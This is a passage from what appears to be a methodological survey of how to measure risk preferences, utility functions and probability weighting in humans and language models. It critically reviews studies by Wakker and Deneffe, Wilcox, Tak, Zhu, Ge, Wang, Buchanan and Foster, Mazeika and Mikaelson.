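Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method recovers the value function without relying on how the agent weights probabilities. The experimenter offers the agent two lotteries that depend on the same coin toss. One pays $16 on heads and $4 on tails. The other pays X on heads and nothing on tails. The experimenter raises X until the agent finds the two equally good, and calls that amount x₁. The experimenter then replaces the $16 with x₁ and finds x₂ in the same way.

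Let v be the agent's value function and w the weight it gives to heads. The two answers imply

w[v(x₁) − v(16)] = (1 − w)[v(4) − v(0)],

w[v(x₂) − v(x₁)] = (1 − w)[v(4) − v(0)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so x₁ is exactly halfway in value between $16 and x₂. The weight w cancels, and it doesn't matter whether it is 0.5 or 0.42, as long as it stays the same from question to question. (To keep it the same for agents that weight the better prize differently from the worse one, heads should always pay more than tails.)

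Here are the results for three agents:

| Agent | Start | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value, weights 50% as 0.5 | $16 | $20.00 | $24.00 | $28.00 |
| Linear value, weights 50% as 0.42 | $16 | $21.52 | $27.05 | $32.57 |
| Square-root value, weights 50% as 0.5 | $16 | $36.00 | $64.00 | $100.00 |

Misweighting probabilities makes the steps longer but keeps them equal in size, so the method correctly finds a linear value function for the agent that the fractile method made look risk-averse. Once the value function is known, one ordinary certainty equivalent is enough to calculate the probability weight. If value is linear and an even chance of $0 or $100 is worth $42 to the agent, then its weight on the 50% chance of $100 is w = 0.42.

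The experimenter doesn't need to state a probability. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that lotteries could depend on an event, such as the success of an operation, or use the word "probably", as long as the person gives that event or word the same weight each time.

The method requires more questions, and they are harder because both options are lotteries. The number of steps is also difficult to plan. With the amounts above, the square-root agent gets from $16 to $100 in three steps, while the expected-value maximiser needs 21. Larger gaps between the prizes on tails would reduce the number of steps but give a coarser curve. The search for X also has no obvious upper limit, whereas a certainty equivalent must lie between the lottery's two prizes. Each answer feeds into the next question, so errors can carry forward as they do in a fractile chain.

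Wakker and Deneffe tested the method on people, using gambles over money and over years of life. Their subjects were more risk-averse about years of life, but the utility functions had similar curvature. They attribute the extra risk aversion to larger departures from expected utility. Someone who had used only certainty equivalents would probably have attributed it to the utility function.

### When varying tastes look like distorted probabilities

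Apparent probability weighting can also arise when every single answer obeys expected utility. Wilcox (2016), in *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents*, considers an agent whose utility function changes at random from one question to the next. In his simplest example, the agent uses u = √x two thirds of the time and u = x² one third of the time. The average exponent is 1, the same as for a risk-neutral agent. For a lottery that pays $100 or nothing, its certainty equivalents are:

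| Chance of $100 | With u = √x | With u = x² | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.25 | $22.36 | $7.62 |
| 50% | $25.00 | $70.71 | $40.24 |
| 95% | $90.25 | $97.47 | $92.66 |

The agent weights every probability correctly, but its average certainty equivalents make it appear to overweight small chances and underweight large ones, as people often seem to. This happens because the certainty equivalent is not a linear function of the exponent, so averaging it over exponents gives a different result from calculating it at the average exponent. Wilcox proves that a suitable distribution of tastes can exactly reproduce a widely used family of weighting functions, over the range of parameters that most studies of people report.

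A language model that gives different answers to the same prompt could be an agent of this kind, or it could have one utility function and make random errors. The crossed-gamble check can help distinguish both cases from real misweighting. If the experimenter builds a chain from this agent's average answers, the three points are $16.19, $40.24 and $69.92, and the agent's average answer for the crossed lottery is $42.48, slightly above the $40.24 midpoint. An agent with linear value that really weighted 50% as 0.4024 would give the same midpoint but value its own crossed lottery at $35.54, well below the midpoint.

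Wilcox suggests that medians may avoid the problem. For the agent in the table, the median answer is always the one it gives with u = √x, so a chain of medians passes the check. In his simulations, though, a median-based estimator worked well for agents with varying tastes but was biased for agents with fixed tastes and ordinary errors. None of the four estimators he tried was unbiased for both kinds of agent.

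The point also applies to price lists, where the amount at which the agent chooses each option half the time is a median. Wilcox's agent takes the sure amount two thirds of the time when it is between $25 and $70.71, so the raw percentages cross 50% at $25. A logistic curve fitted to an evenly spaced list from $0 to $100 would cross 50% at about $40, because the fit has to match the overall share of sure choices. If the raw percentages have a flat stretch, the fitted switch point may be closer to a mean than to the median.

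### An early test on GPT-3.5

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 25 budgets per run, each with 100 points to divide between two assets at different prices. Only one of the two assets would pay out. They checked whether any utility function over the pairs of payoffs could explain all 25 decisions. On their consistency index, where 1 means no violations, the model averaged 0.998 and human subjects 0.980. The model's score fell to 0.901 when the prompt gave the price of each asset in points instead of the amount that one point would buy, and to 0.843 when the model had to pick from 11 preset divisions.

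This test can't detect violations of independence, because an agent that weights 50% as 0.42 also maximises a function of the two payoffs and would score 1. But Chen and colleagues separately estimated the weight on the better of two equally likely outcomes, and got 0.508 for the model and 0.618 for people. By the formula above, the model's weight would shift a crossed gamble by only 0.004 on the value scale, compared with 0.056 for the human weight. They estimated preferences only under the original prompt, because choices under the other two formats were too inconsistent.

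### Testing the four axioms one at a time

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families on each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found violations. The tests always used the model's most probable next token, so random sampling cannot explain these violations.

| Axiom | What the model had to do | What counted as a violation |
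|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer the same question twice, with the options swapped | Choosing different options, or calling them incomparable |
| Transitivity | Compare three options in pairs | A cycle |
| Continuity | Choose between a sure $20 and a p% chance of $30 (otherwise $10), with p from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 | Switching more than once |
| Independence | Compare two lotteries, then compare them again after mixing both with a third | A reversed preference |

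Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied with the expected-utility assumptions more often than models that did not, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models that don't reason first often fail even basic requirements, and they estimate preferences only for reasoning models. Steering a model towards an emotion, through the prompt or by changing its internal activations, modestly lowered compliance.

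Low scores are clearer evidence that a model violates the assumptions than high scores are that it satisfies them. A model that picked at random between two options would be transitive on three quarters of triples, since only two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. A model that always answered "A" would pass the transitivity example that Tak and colleagues give, but it would fail the completeness test, which in effect measures order bias.

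No finite set of choices can refute continuity, because continuity only requires that some matching probability exist. The test with $20 checks whether a higher chance of $30 ever makes the lottery less attractive, so it tests dominance. The printed example for independence also involves dominance. Both options pay $10 with a 33% chance, and otherwise one pays $30 and the other $20. Every agent that respects dominance chooses the option with $30, including agents that show the Allais pattern. If the other questions were similar, an agent could weight probabilities heavily and still get a perfect score.

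In the prompts for continuity and independence, Tak and colleagues also told the model to maximise its monetary gain, to ensure a strict ordering of the options. The answers therefore show whether the model can pursue a stated goal consistently, but they are weak evidence of what it prefers when nobody gives it a goal.

Their separate estimates of probability weighting are more relevant to the fractile method. With reasoning on and no emotional steering, Qwen3-4B had nearly straight weighting and utility functions. These estimates come from lotteries that pay one prize or nothing, where the two functions can offset each other. An agent with u = √x that also weighted a chance p as √p would value every such lottery at exactly its expected value. But it would value an even chance of $25 or $100 at about $72.90, above the expected value of $62.50. A few lotteries with two positive prizes would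 rule out such offsetting.

### Mapping choices in a probability triangle

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, looked at a whole space of lotteries at once. Their lotteries all pay $0, $50 or $100 and differ only in the probabilities, so each one is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three sure amounts. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, the expected utility of a lottery is

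p₁₀₀ + p₅₀ u(50),

where p₁₀₀ and p₅₀ are the chances of $100 and $50. Lotteries that are equally good therefore lie on straight, parallel lines. For the square-root agent, u(50) is about 0.71, so it would give up 10 percentage points of the chance of $50 for about 7 points of the chance of $100, wherever in the triangle it starts. In cumulative prospect theory, which combines weighted probabilities with a curved value function, the rate of exchange varies and the lines fan out.

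Zhu and colleagues drew the map for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, by having it make 3,000 choices, each between two lotteries. After each choice, they kept the lottery it chose and replaced the other with a new one drawn at random from the triangle. They showed the model only the current pair, in random order, and told it not to explain its reasoning.

Lotteries that the model likes survive longer, so the sequence spends more time in the parts of the triangle it prefers. This gives a precise measure if each lottery z has a positive score π(z) and the model chooses z′ over z with probability

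π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′)).

In the long run, the time spent near a lottery is then proportional to its score, π. The logistic choice model has this form, with π equal to exp(β × expected utility). An expected-utility agent with logistic noise would therefore produce a map with straight, parallel contours.

Zhu and colleagues report that the contours for Gemma-2-9B did not qualitatively match the predictions of either expected utility theory or cumulative prospect theory. They conclude that theories of human risky choice may not carry over to language models.

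That conclusion rests on a visual comparison. The researchers plotted prospect theory's predictions for a single pair of parameter values, and did not fit either theory to the choices or report its prediction error. The 3,000 choices also contain less information than their number suggests, because a lottery that keeps winning is counted again each time. The method also assumes that one score per lottery governs every choice. If the model's preferences are cyclical, the sequence will still settle into some pattern, but the map will no longer show what the model prefers. The results therefore give reason to doubt that one utility function describes this model, but they do not identify which assumption fails.

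### Reasoning and conversational models

A comparison of 20 models by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, covers more models with fewer lotteries. It uses three basic pairs:

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

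Ge and colleagues presented each pair as gains and as losses, in both orders, and with three different requests for an explanation. Some prompts stated the probabilities, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. They asked each model the resulting 324 questions ten times each. For comparison, 360 people faced the same pairs.

The models fell into two groups. Among the best-known models, the choice frequencies of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-payoff maximiser. For the conversational models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people, and the highest correlation between any of these models and people was 0.42. People's correlation with the payoff maximiser was only 0.14.

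Ge and colleagues compared pairs of open models with a similar base. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. The Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families showed the same split. Tests of intermediate versions of Olmo 3 found no systematic effect of the later stages of training, so Ge and colleagues suspect that the difference arises in the first round of fine-tuning on examples.

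If a model always maximises expected payoff, its utility function is a straight line and it satisfies all the axioms. But a low correlation doesn't show that a model violates them. The three basic pairs use different prizes, so any combination of answers to them fits some increasing utility function. The stronger evidence that the conversational models violate the axioms is that their choices often changed when the options were swapped or when gains became losses. Order barely affected the reasoning models. Most of the questions (288 of 324) listed past payoffs instead of stating probabilities, and the conversational models moved much further from payoff maximisation on these than most of the best-known reasoning models did.

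The study also provides little evidence about probability weighting. Ge and colleagues fitted a weighting function to each model's choices, with a parameter that is below 1 when an agent overweights small chances and above 1 when it underweights them. On questions with stated probabilities, they estimated this parameter at 0.81 for GPT-5.1 and 1.16 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. Both fits predicted choices with correlations that round to 1.00. Three pairs are evidently too few to determine the parameter when a model's choices are this regular, and Ge and colleagues warn against treating the fitted values as precise.

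Their first pair is the second choice in the Allais example above. They could test independence directly by adding only the first choice, which gives both options an additional 66% chance of $96.

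## Utility functions estimated from language models

No published study seems to have run a full fractile chain on a language model. Mikaelson and colleagues measured certainty equivalents for single lotteries, which is only the first step of a chain. Researchers have instead estimated utility functions from models' decisions to accept or decline risky jobs, choices between two lotteries or portfolios, and stated preferences between two events.

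### Accepting and declining contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* comes closest to a chain. The researchers offered Llama, GPT and Claude models nine programming jobs in a row. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each job, the model stated how likely it was to succeed, then accepted or declined. Each model went through 512 such series, with jobs chosen so that it could solve about half of them.

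An agent that maximises expected utility accepts a contract when its chance of success is above some threshold, which may depend on its profit so far. Let w be the current profit and p the threshold. At the threshold, accepting and declining are equally good:

p·u(w+1) + (1−p)·u(w−1) = u(w).

This rearranges to

u(w+1) − u(w) = [(1−p)/p] × [u(w) − u(w−1)],

so each threshold gives the value of the next dollar relative to the last one. If the threshold is 50%, the two dollars are worth the same. If it is 60%, the next dollar is worth two thirds as much as the last, and if it is 80%, a quarter as much.

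The researchers set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 and calculated the other utilities outwards from these two values. An agent with a 60% threshold at every level of profit would get u(2) = 1.67, u(3) = 2.11 and u(−1) = −1.5. This is a form of the probability-equivalent method, but an error in one threshold carries into later estimates, as in a fractile chain. If the threshold at a profit of $1 is measured as 70% instead of 60%, every utility step above $1 is 36% too small.

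In the estimates, all the models were risk-averse at every profit level. For most, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient was roughly constant at profits of −$2 and above, and lower at profits below −$2. A single threshold at each profit level reproduced nearly all the decisions to accept or decline. The researchers conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational, given the chances of success that the models reported.

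The method cannot produce a decreasing utility function, because (1−p)/p is positive for any threshold p between 0 and 1. The researchers point out that all the utility functions increase with profit, as rationality requires, but this is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The method also cannot fit the thresholds badly, since it turns 17 thresholds (for profits from −$8 to $8) into 17 free utility values.

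The accuracy of the thresholds is a real test, but the researchers scored each threshold on the same decisions they had chosen it to fit. This matters most for profit levels with few decisions. To have a profit of $8 before the ninth contract, a model must have solved eight tasks in a row, which was possible in only about two of the 512 series. Some threshold will nearly always fit two decisions, and the reported average gives each profit level the same weight. A better test would estimate the thresholds on half of the series and predict the decisions in the other half. Another would compare the threshold at $0 on the first contract with the threshold at $0 on later ones, which should be equal if utility depends only on profit.

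The instructions may also have produced some of the risk aversion. They told the model to maximise profit, which implies a threshold of 50%, but also to decline any contract unless it was confident of success. A model that followed the second instruction would look risk-averse regardless of how it valued money.

### Fitting many functional forms

Wang and colleagues used the more common method of fitting utility functions to choices between randomly generated lotteries. In some pairs, but not all, the two lotteries had the same expected value. They combined the logistic choice rule with many utility functions, including linear, quadratic and power functions, the value function from prospect theory, and functions that are concave in some places and convex in others. For each function they computed a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best fit, partly because a search for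 the best fit can get stuck on a mediocre one.

They then predicted choices that they had left out of the fit:

| Model | Type | Choices predicted | Best form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | pre-trained only | 69.6% | Epstein–Zin |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pre-trained only | 74.9% | power (CRRA) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 93.9% | Epstein–Zin |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 82.7% | power (CRRA) |
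| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | mathematics | 73.7% | Epstein–Zin |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | reasoning | 60.1% | SAHA |

The utility functions described the two instruction-tuned models, which had further training in following requests, best. In their summary, Wang and colleagues contrast these with pre-trained models, which have only learned to continue text, and with models "aligned" by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When discussing the results, however, they call the RLHF models reasoning models. The study covered only six small models, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

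An accuracy figure like 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a trivial rule would score and what the highest achievable score is. If a model takes the safer lottery 65% of the time, always predicting "safer" is right 65% of the time. The highest achievable score is below 100% when the model's answers are partly random. If a model picks its favoured option 75% of the time on every question, even its true utility function predicts only 75% of its answers. Qwen2.5-7B's 74.9% could therefore come from a noisy agent that has a utility function, or from a consistent agent that follows some other rule. Asking each test question many times would help to separate these cases, because the fitted function also predicts how often the model should choose each option.

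The best result in the table, for the model whose choices were easiest to predict, used Epstein–Zin preferences. Economists designed these for choices over time. Wang and colleagues note that this form assigns a value to a whole lottery rather than a utility to each prize, so they could not draw it as a curve over money. For that model, they therefore did not obtain the kind of u(x) that the fractile method is meant to find.

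The same study shows that a model can have a stable risk score even when no single utility function predicts its choices well, so the score can't replace a test of fit. The researchers gave the models a 13-question survey of risk tolerance that financial planners use, and averaged the scores over 20 runs. With a neutral prompt, all six models scored between 22.7 and 27.8, which the survey classes as average, and the scores varied little from run to run. The DeepSeek model scored 24.9, but the best utility function for it predicted only 60% of its lottery choices.

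### Reading utilities from logits

Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between portfolios, each described by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ in percent. The models had to answer with a single letter. For the seven open-weight models, the researchers read the logits of the letters directly. For the five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they estimated the choice probabilities mainly from repeated answers. None of the models reasoned before answering in the main experiment.

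Before estimating anything, they ran six diagnostics:

| Diagnostic | What it measures | Range over the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Probability that the answer is one of the letters offered | 0.76–1.00 |
| Reflexivity | When both options are the same portfolio, 1 if the letters are equally likely and 0 if one letter always wins | 0.00–0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Share of pairs in which a portfolio with higher return and lower risk is the likelier choice | 1.00 |
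| Transitivity | When a beats b and b beats c, share of cases in which a beats c | 0.86–1.00 |
| Continuity | As one portfolio changes gradually from worse to better than another, whether the preference passes through indifference | 1.00 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 1 if adding a third portfolio, worse than both others, leaves their relative odds unchanged | 0.12–0.92 |

The last of the six conditions differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. None of them tests that axiom, because the portfolios come without stated probabilities. The continuity test is easy to pass because the researchers apply it only when the model prefers one end of the path to the fixed portfolio and the fixed portfolio to the other end.

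The models did well when one portfolio was clearly better and poorly when irrelevant features changed. Buchanan and Foster counted how often an open-weight model chose the same position after they swapped the two portfolios. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that required trading return against risk, and in 42% of those where the fitted function valued both portfolios equally. Position bias could therefore distort the fractile method, which locates certainty equivalents using questions near indifference. Buchanan and Foster corrected for position by presenting each pair in both orders and taking half the difference between the two logit gaps. The subtraction removes any advantage for the first option, because that advantage has the same sign in both orders.

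The sensitivity to added options is more serious for a cardinal reading. Buchanan and Foster find that a third option changes the strength of a preference more than its direction, and if logits are utilities, the strength is the cardinal part. Gemma 4's index of 0.12 corresponds to the odds between two portfolios changing by a factor of about 15 when a worse third one is added.

These scores don't rank the models fairly because both indices depend on the size of a model's logits. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on added options and Gemma 4 the worst, but Gemma's logits respond nearly forty times as strongly to return. If we treat each average score as a single typical comparison and convert it into return, the third option had an effect equivalent to about 4 percentage points of return for Llama and 2 for Gemma. The ranking also reverses for position, which decided 4% of Gemma's real tradeoffs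 and 14% of Llama's, although Gemma scored 0 for reflexivity and Llama 0.84.

### What the quadratic form adds

To turn the logits into a utility function, Buchanan and Foster assume that utility is quadratic in the return x, with u(x) = x − βx². The average of x² is σ² + μ², so the expected utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

The model's logit gap between portfolios A and B should be κ(V_A − V_B), where V is a portfolio's utility and κ converts utility into logits. A regression of the gaps on the differences in μ and in σ² + μ² gives κ and κβ. Dividing κβ by κ gives β, which is positive if the model is risk-averse.

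In this experiment, a portfolio's expected utility can be calculated from μ and σ alone because the utility function is quadratic. With most other utility functions, it would also depend on the rest of the distribution. The choices show only how the model trades return against risk. A model that scored portfolios by a rule of thumb, such as the return minus a fraction of the standard deviation, could make similar choices without having a utility function over returns.

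The assumption also has an odd consequence, because a quadratic utility function peaks at x = 1/(2β) and then falls. All twelve estimates of β were positive, from about 0.003 for the two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Ministral's function peaks at a return of 44%, which implies that the model would prefer a return of 44% to one of 60%. Some portfolios in the experiment could easily return more than 44%, since their standard deviations go up to 55%.

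The difference between the estimates is large in practical terms. If the standard deviation of a portfolio with a 10% expected return rose from 30% to 40%, the fitted functions imply that the expected return would have to rise to about 12.3% to offset the added risk for Qwen 3 (8B) and to about 22.6% for Ministral. The Ministral figure is an extrapolation, because the experiment offered no return above 18%.

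For the open-weight models, the function explained 89–98% of the variation in logit gaps. However, Buchanan and Foster had selected the pairs to estimate β as precisely as possible, which favours pairs with large differences in return and risk. On randomly drawn pairs, the function explained 48–71% of the variation. The estimates of β changed by no more than 12%, so the average tradeoff was stable even though the function missed much of the variation between individual questions. Buchanan and Foster measured fit on the same choices they used to estimate the parameters, and they did not test how well the original models' functions predict unseen choices.

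Prompt wording affected some estimates far more than the selection of pairs did. When a compact list replaced the full sentences, β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 for Ministral and from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is almost risk-neutral, for Llama-3.1-8B. Both changes are at least as large as most of the differences between models. Monotonicity was perfect with every wording.

When Buchanan and Foster prompted four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the models responded more strongly to return, but the position effect grew proportionally more. Tak and colleagues, by contrast, found that models that reason first comply better with the axioms. The two studies tested different things, and prompting an ordinary model to explain its reasoning may work differently from training a model to reason.

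### Recovering an installed utility function

An estimate of a model's utility function is hard to check because the true function is usually unknown. Buchanan and Foster therefore trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B to have known utility functions. They trained each model's logit gaps to match κ(V_A − V_B) for a chosen β, which was 0.0001 for one model and 0.0045 for the other. The training objective also penalised position effects, preference cycles, answers outside the menu and changes in the odds when a worse third option appeared. They then applied their estimation method to portfolios not used in training.

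| | Near risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Installed β | 0.0001 | 0.0045 |
| Recovered β (standard error) | 0.000087 (0.000003) | 0.004560 (0.000017) |
| Variation in logit gaps explained | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Reflexivity | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The recovered values are close enough to the targets for any practical purpose. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but this is inconsistent with their standard errors. The targets are about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates, so the training or the estimation introduced a small error that the intervals don't cover.

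The control shows that the estimator works on a model that has a quadratic utility function. It also shows that a score in the high eighties, such as the same Llama model's 89% before training, is clearly lower than what a model with such a function achieves. But the researchers used the same formula to train the models and to measure them. A harder control would be to train a model to use a different function, such as √x, or to distort probabilities, and check whether the method can detect that the quadratic form is wrong.

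An earlier version of the training left out most of the extra terms and taught the model only the utility differences. For the near risk-neutral target, the estimate of β was correct to four decimal places and the fit explained over 99.9% of the variation, yet the model scored only 0.61 for reflexivity and 0.36 for added options. So a model can have a known utility function for choices between two portfolios and still change its odds when a third is added. A model that fails these diagnostics may therefore still have a measurable utility function, but an accurate estimate of β doesn't prove that the preference holds outside the format in which it was measured.

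Wang and colleagues took a similar approach with lotteries, training models on choices generated by a target utility function. They report that this training changed risk preferences more reliably than instructions or examples in the prompt did.

### A cardinal scale from noise

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated utilities for events instead of amounts of money. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. Because 500 events make nearly 125,000 pairs, they concentrated on the comparisons likely to be most informative. They presented each pair they used in both orders.

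Their random utility model assumes that the utility of each event x varies from answer to answer, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fitted means serve as the utilities.

The estimated utilities are cardinal even when no question involves a lottery. Suppose the random part of every comparison is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a model chooses x over y 69% of the time, the utility gap between them is 0.5, because Φ(0.5) = 0.69. If it also chooses y over z 69% of the time, the gap between x and z is 1, and the model should choose x over z 84% of the time. Without noise, the model would always choose the option with higher utility, and its choices would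 show only the order.

The scale therefore measures how reliably a model tells two outcomes apart, which may be only weakly related to how it would gamble on them. A model may always choose $50 over $49 because 50 is obviously the larger number, and on this scale the extra dollar would look like a very large gain. Bujold, Seak and colleagues used the same principle to estimate riskless utility in monkeys, and the curves differed from those based on gambles.

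Position effects can also distort the scale. As with price lists, pooling responses from both orders of the options can make a consistent model's choices look noisy. The apparent noise then reflects the strength of the position effect, not random variation in utility.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more decisive preferences and fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% under random choice. This supports an ordering of the events, but as the researchers note, completeness and transitivity determine a utility function only up to order-preserving transformations.

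Mazeika and colleagues also test whether a model values a lottery at its expected utility. One can treat the lottery as another item to compare and estimate its utility from choice frequencies, as with any event. If one event has a utility of 0 and another a utility of 2, an even chance of the two should have a utility of 1. If this pattern holds for many lotteries with different probabilities, the utility scale inferred from noise in the model's choices agrees with the scale implied by its choices between gambles, which would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

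A failure would be more ambiguous, because a model that values the lottery at 0.4 may violate expected utility or may satisfy it with a utility function that is a curved transformation of the noise scale. A researcher can distinguish these cases by checking whether a single transformation fits all the lotteries. Some rough agreement with expected utility is also unavoidable, because any sensible chooser will value the lottery between 0 and 2.

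### Parameters that the choices cannot separate

Two different agents may give identical answers to every question in an experiment. If so, more data of the same kind cannot show which one the model resembles, even if both fit its answers well.

This is sometimes harmless. When answers are sampled, doubling both a model's logits and its temperature leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. Buchanan and Foster therefore can't separate κ from the temperature unless they know the temperature, but this doesn't affect β, which is a ratio in which both cancel.

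The contract experiment estimates a model's utility function from its decisions and its reported chances of success, so the estimate will be wrong if the model acts on different beliefs from those it reports. Suppose a risk-neutral model reports an 80% chance of success whenever it acts as if the chance were 50%. It will accept contracts only when it reports at least 80%, and the formula will give it a utility function in which each dollar is worth a quarter of the one before. The study found that all the models were overconfident, so inflated reports might account for some or all of the apparent risk aversion.

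*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* acknowledges that reported confidence may differ from the confidence that guides decisions, but replies that the reports predict the decisions well. This shows that the reports rank the contracts correctly. But relabelling every 50% as 80%, and stretching the other values to match, would change the utility curve without changing the ranking or the accuracy of the thresholds.

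To separate beliefs from utilities, the experimenter could instead offer the model a choice between a contract and a lottery with the same two payoffs, a gain or loss of $1, and vary the lottery's stated chance of winning. Since the prizes are the same, a model with any increasing utility function prefers the option it believes is more likely to win. If the model switches to the lottery when its stated chance reaches 50%, on tasks where the model reports an 80% chance of success, its reports are inflated, provided it treats stated probabilities and its own chances of success in the same way.

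Simulation can reveal such problems before an experiment begins. The researcher invents agents with known parameters, works out their answers to the planned questions, adds a realistic amount of noise and fits the model to the noisy answers. If the fit often returns the wrong parameters, the experiment needs different questions.

### Models that can fit almost anything

*Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) measures the flexibility of methods that predict certainty equivalents, because a good fit is weak evidence for a model that could have fit any data.

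Each method can be tested on invented agents as well as real ones. An invented agent gives every lottery a certainty equivalent (the sure amount it values as much as the lottery) between the lottery's two prizes, but these amounts need not follow any economic theory. Each method uses a sample of the agent's answers to predict its certainty equivalents for 1,000 further lotteries. The method's error, compared with the error from predicting the expected value, shows how restrictive the method is. If it predicts invented agents nearly as well as real ones, its success with real ones reveals little about how they choose.

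The paper compares this with completeness, the share of the possible improvement over the expected-value rule that a method achieves on real data. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom.) The data are 4,459 certainty equivalents that 179 people gave for 25 lotteries. A two-parameter version of cumulative prospect theory was nearly as complete as the full version and much more restrictive. The paper also tests how well language models predict the human answers, but warns that the models may have seen this public dataset in training.

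This check is still needed when the utility model is tested on unseen choices. Such a test can detect that the utility model has fitted random errors, because those errors don't repeat, but not that it is flexible enough to learn any regular pattern. Suppose a language model always picks the lottery whose worst prize is higher. A strongly concave utility function will predict most of its choices, including new ones, even though the language model never trades off one prize against another.

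Distinguishing the rule from a utility function requires questions on which they predict different choices. The rule selects a sure $11 over a lottery that pays $1,000 with probability 99.9% and $10 otherwise. An agent maximizing a utility function would choose the $11 only if the function were so concave that it made absurd predictions about other choices. Experimenters who plan to fit many functional forms, as Wang and colleagues did, could first fit them to the choices that several such rules produce on the planned questions. If the forms predict 90% of those choices, then predicting 90% of a language model's choices is not evidence that the model has a utility function.

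## How far the results change with wording, stakes and beneficiary

If a model has one utility function for money, rewording a gamble should not change its certainty equivalent. With higher stakes, though, the same curved function can imply a different percentage risk premium, such as a small one at $10 and a larger one at $10 million. Changing who receives the money, or what it buys, gives the model a different outcome to value. A shift in the answers is therefore the clearest evidence against a single function when only the wording has changed.

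### Rewording the same gamble

Mikaelson and colleagues tested how four frontier models respond to changes in wording when choosing between the lottery over 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They wrote 37 structural variants, which rewrite the prompt, and 31 semantic variants, which add a sentence to it. One structural variant gives the chance as "5 in 10 times", another puts the options in a table, and others adopt the tone of a drill sergeant or a detective novel. Semantic variants add, for example, that it is a Tuesday or that most people choose the sure amount. They also varied the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the model saw the 11 sure amounts together or in separate prompts.

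| Model | Variation between repeats | Structural variants | Semantic variants | Option order | Together or separate | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All scores are in tokens. The score for repeats is a standard deviation, and the others measure how far the certainty equivalent moved, so a lower score means a more stable model. Mikaelson and colleagues write that Opus 5 is substantially more stable than the other three, but in their table it was the least stable on every measure.

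Opus 5's shifts are large enough to change the shape of a fitted curve. In a separate experiment, its certainty equivalent for this lottery was 9.10 tokens. A range of 1.46 tokens centred on that value runs from about 8.4 to 9.8. The power function matching the lower end has an exponent of 0.80 and is clearly concave, while the one matching the upper end has an exponent of 0.98 and is almost a straight line.

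Some variants change more than the wording, so they may exaggerate Opus 5's sensitivity to wording. One adds a sentence telling the model that its tokens convert to compute credits for it, and another promises a charity donation in proportion to the tokens. Two structural variants tell the model to maximise its tokens. This objection doesn't apply to the order of the options, which changed Opus 5's result by almost a whole token. Buchanan and Foster found similar position effects in other models when two options were close in value.

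A score of zero in the table can also miss some changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's true certainty equivalent could move from 9.1 to 9.9 without changing any of its answers, because the list contains only whole tokens. The scores for structural and semantic variants leave out a fifth of the estimates, so a model could score zero even if about half a dozen variants of each kind changed its estimate.

### Older and newer OpenAI models

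Mikaelson and colleagues also compared fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in three sizes. They varied the order, the answer format, how the sure amounts were presented and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. They did not run the structural and semantic variants on these models, so the comparison measures sensitivity to format, not to phrasing.

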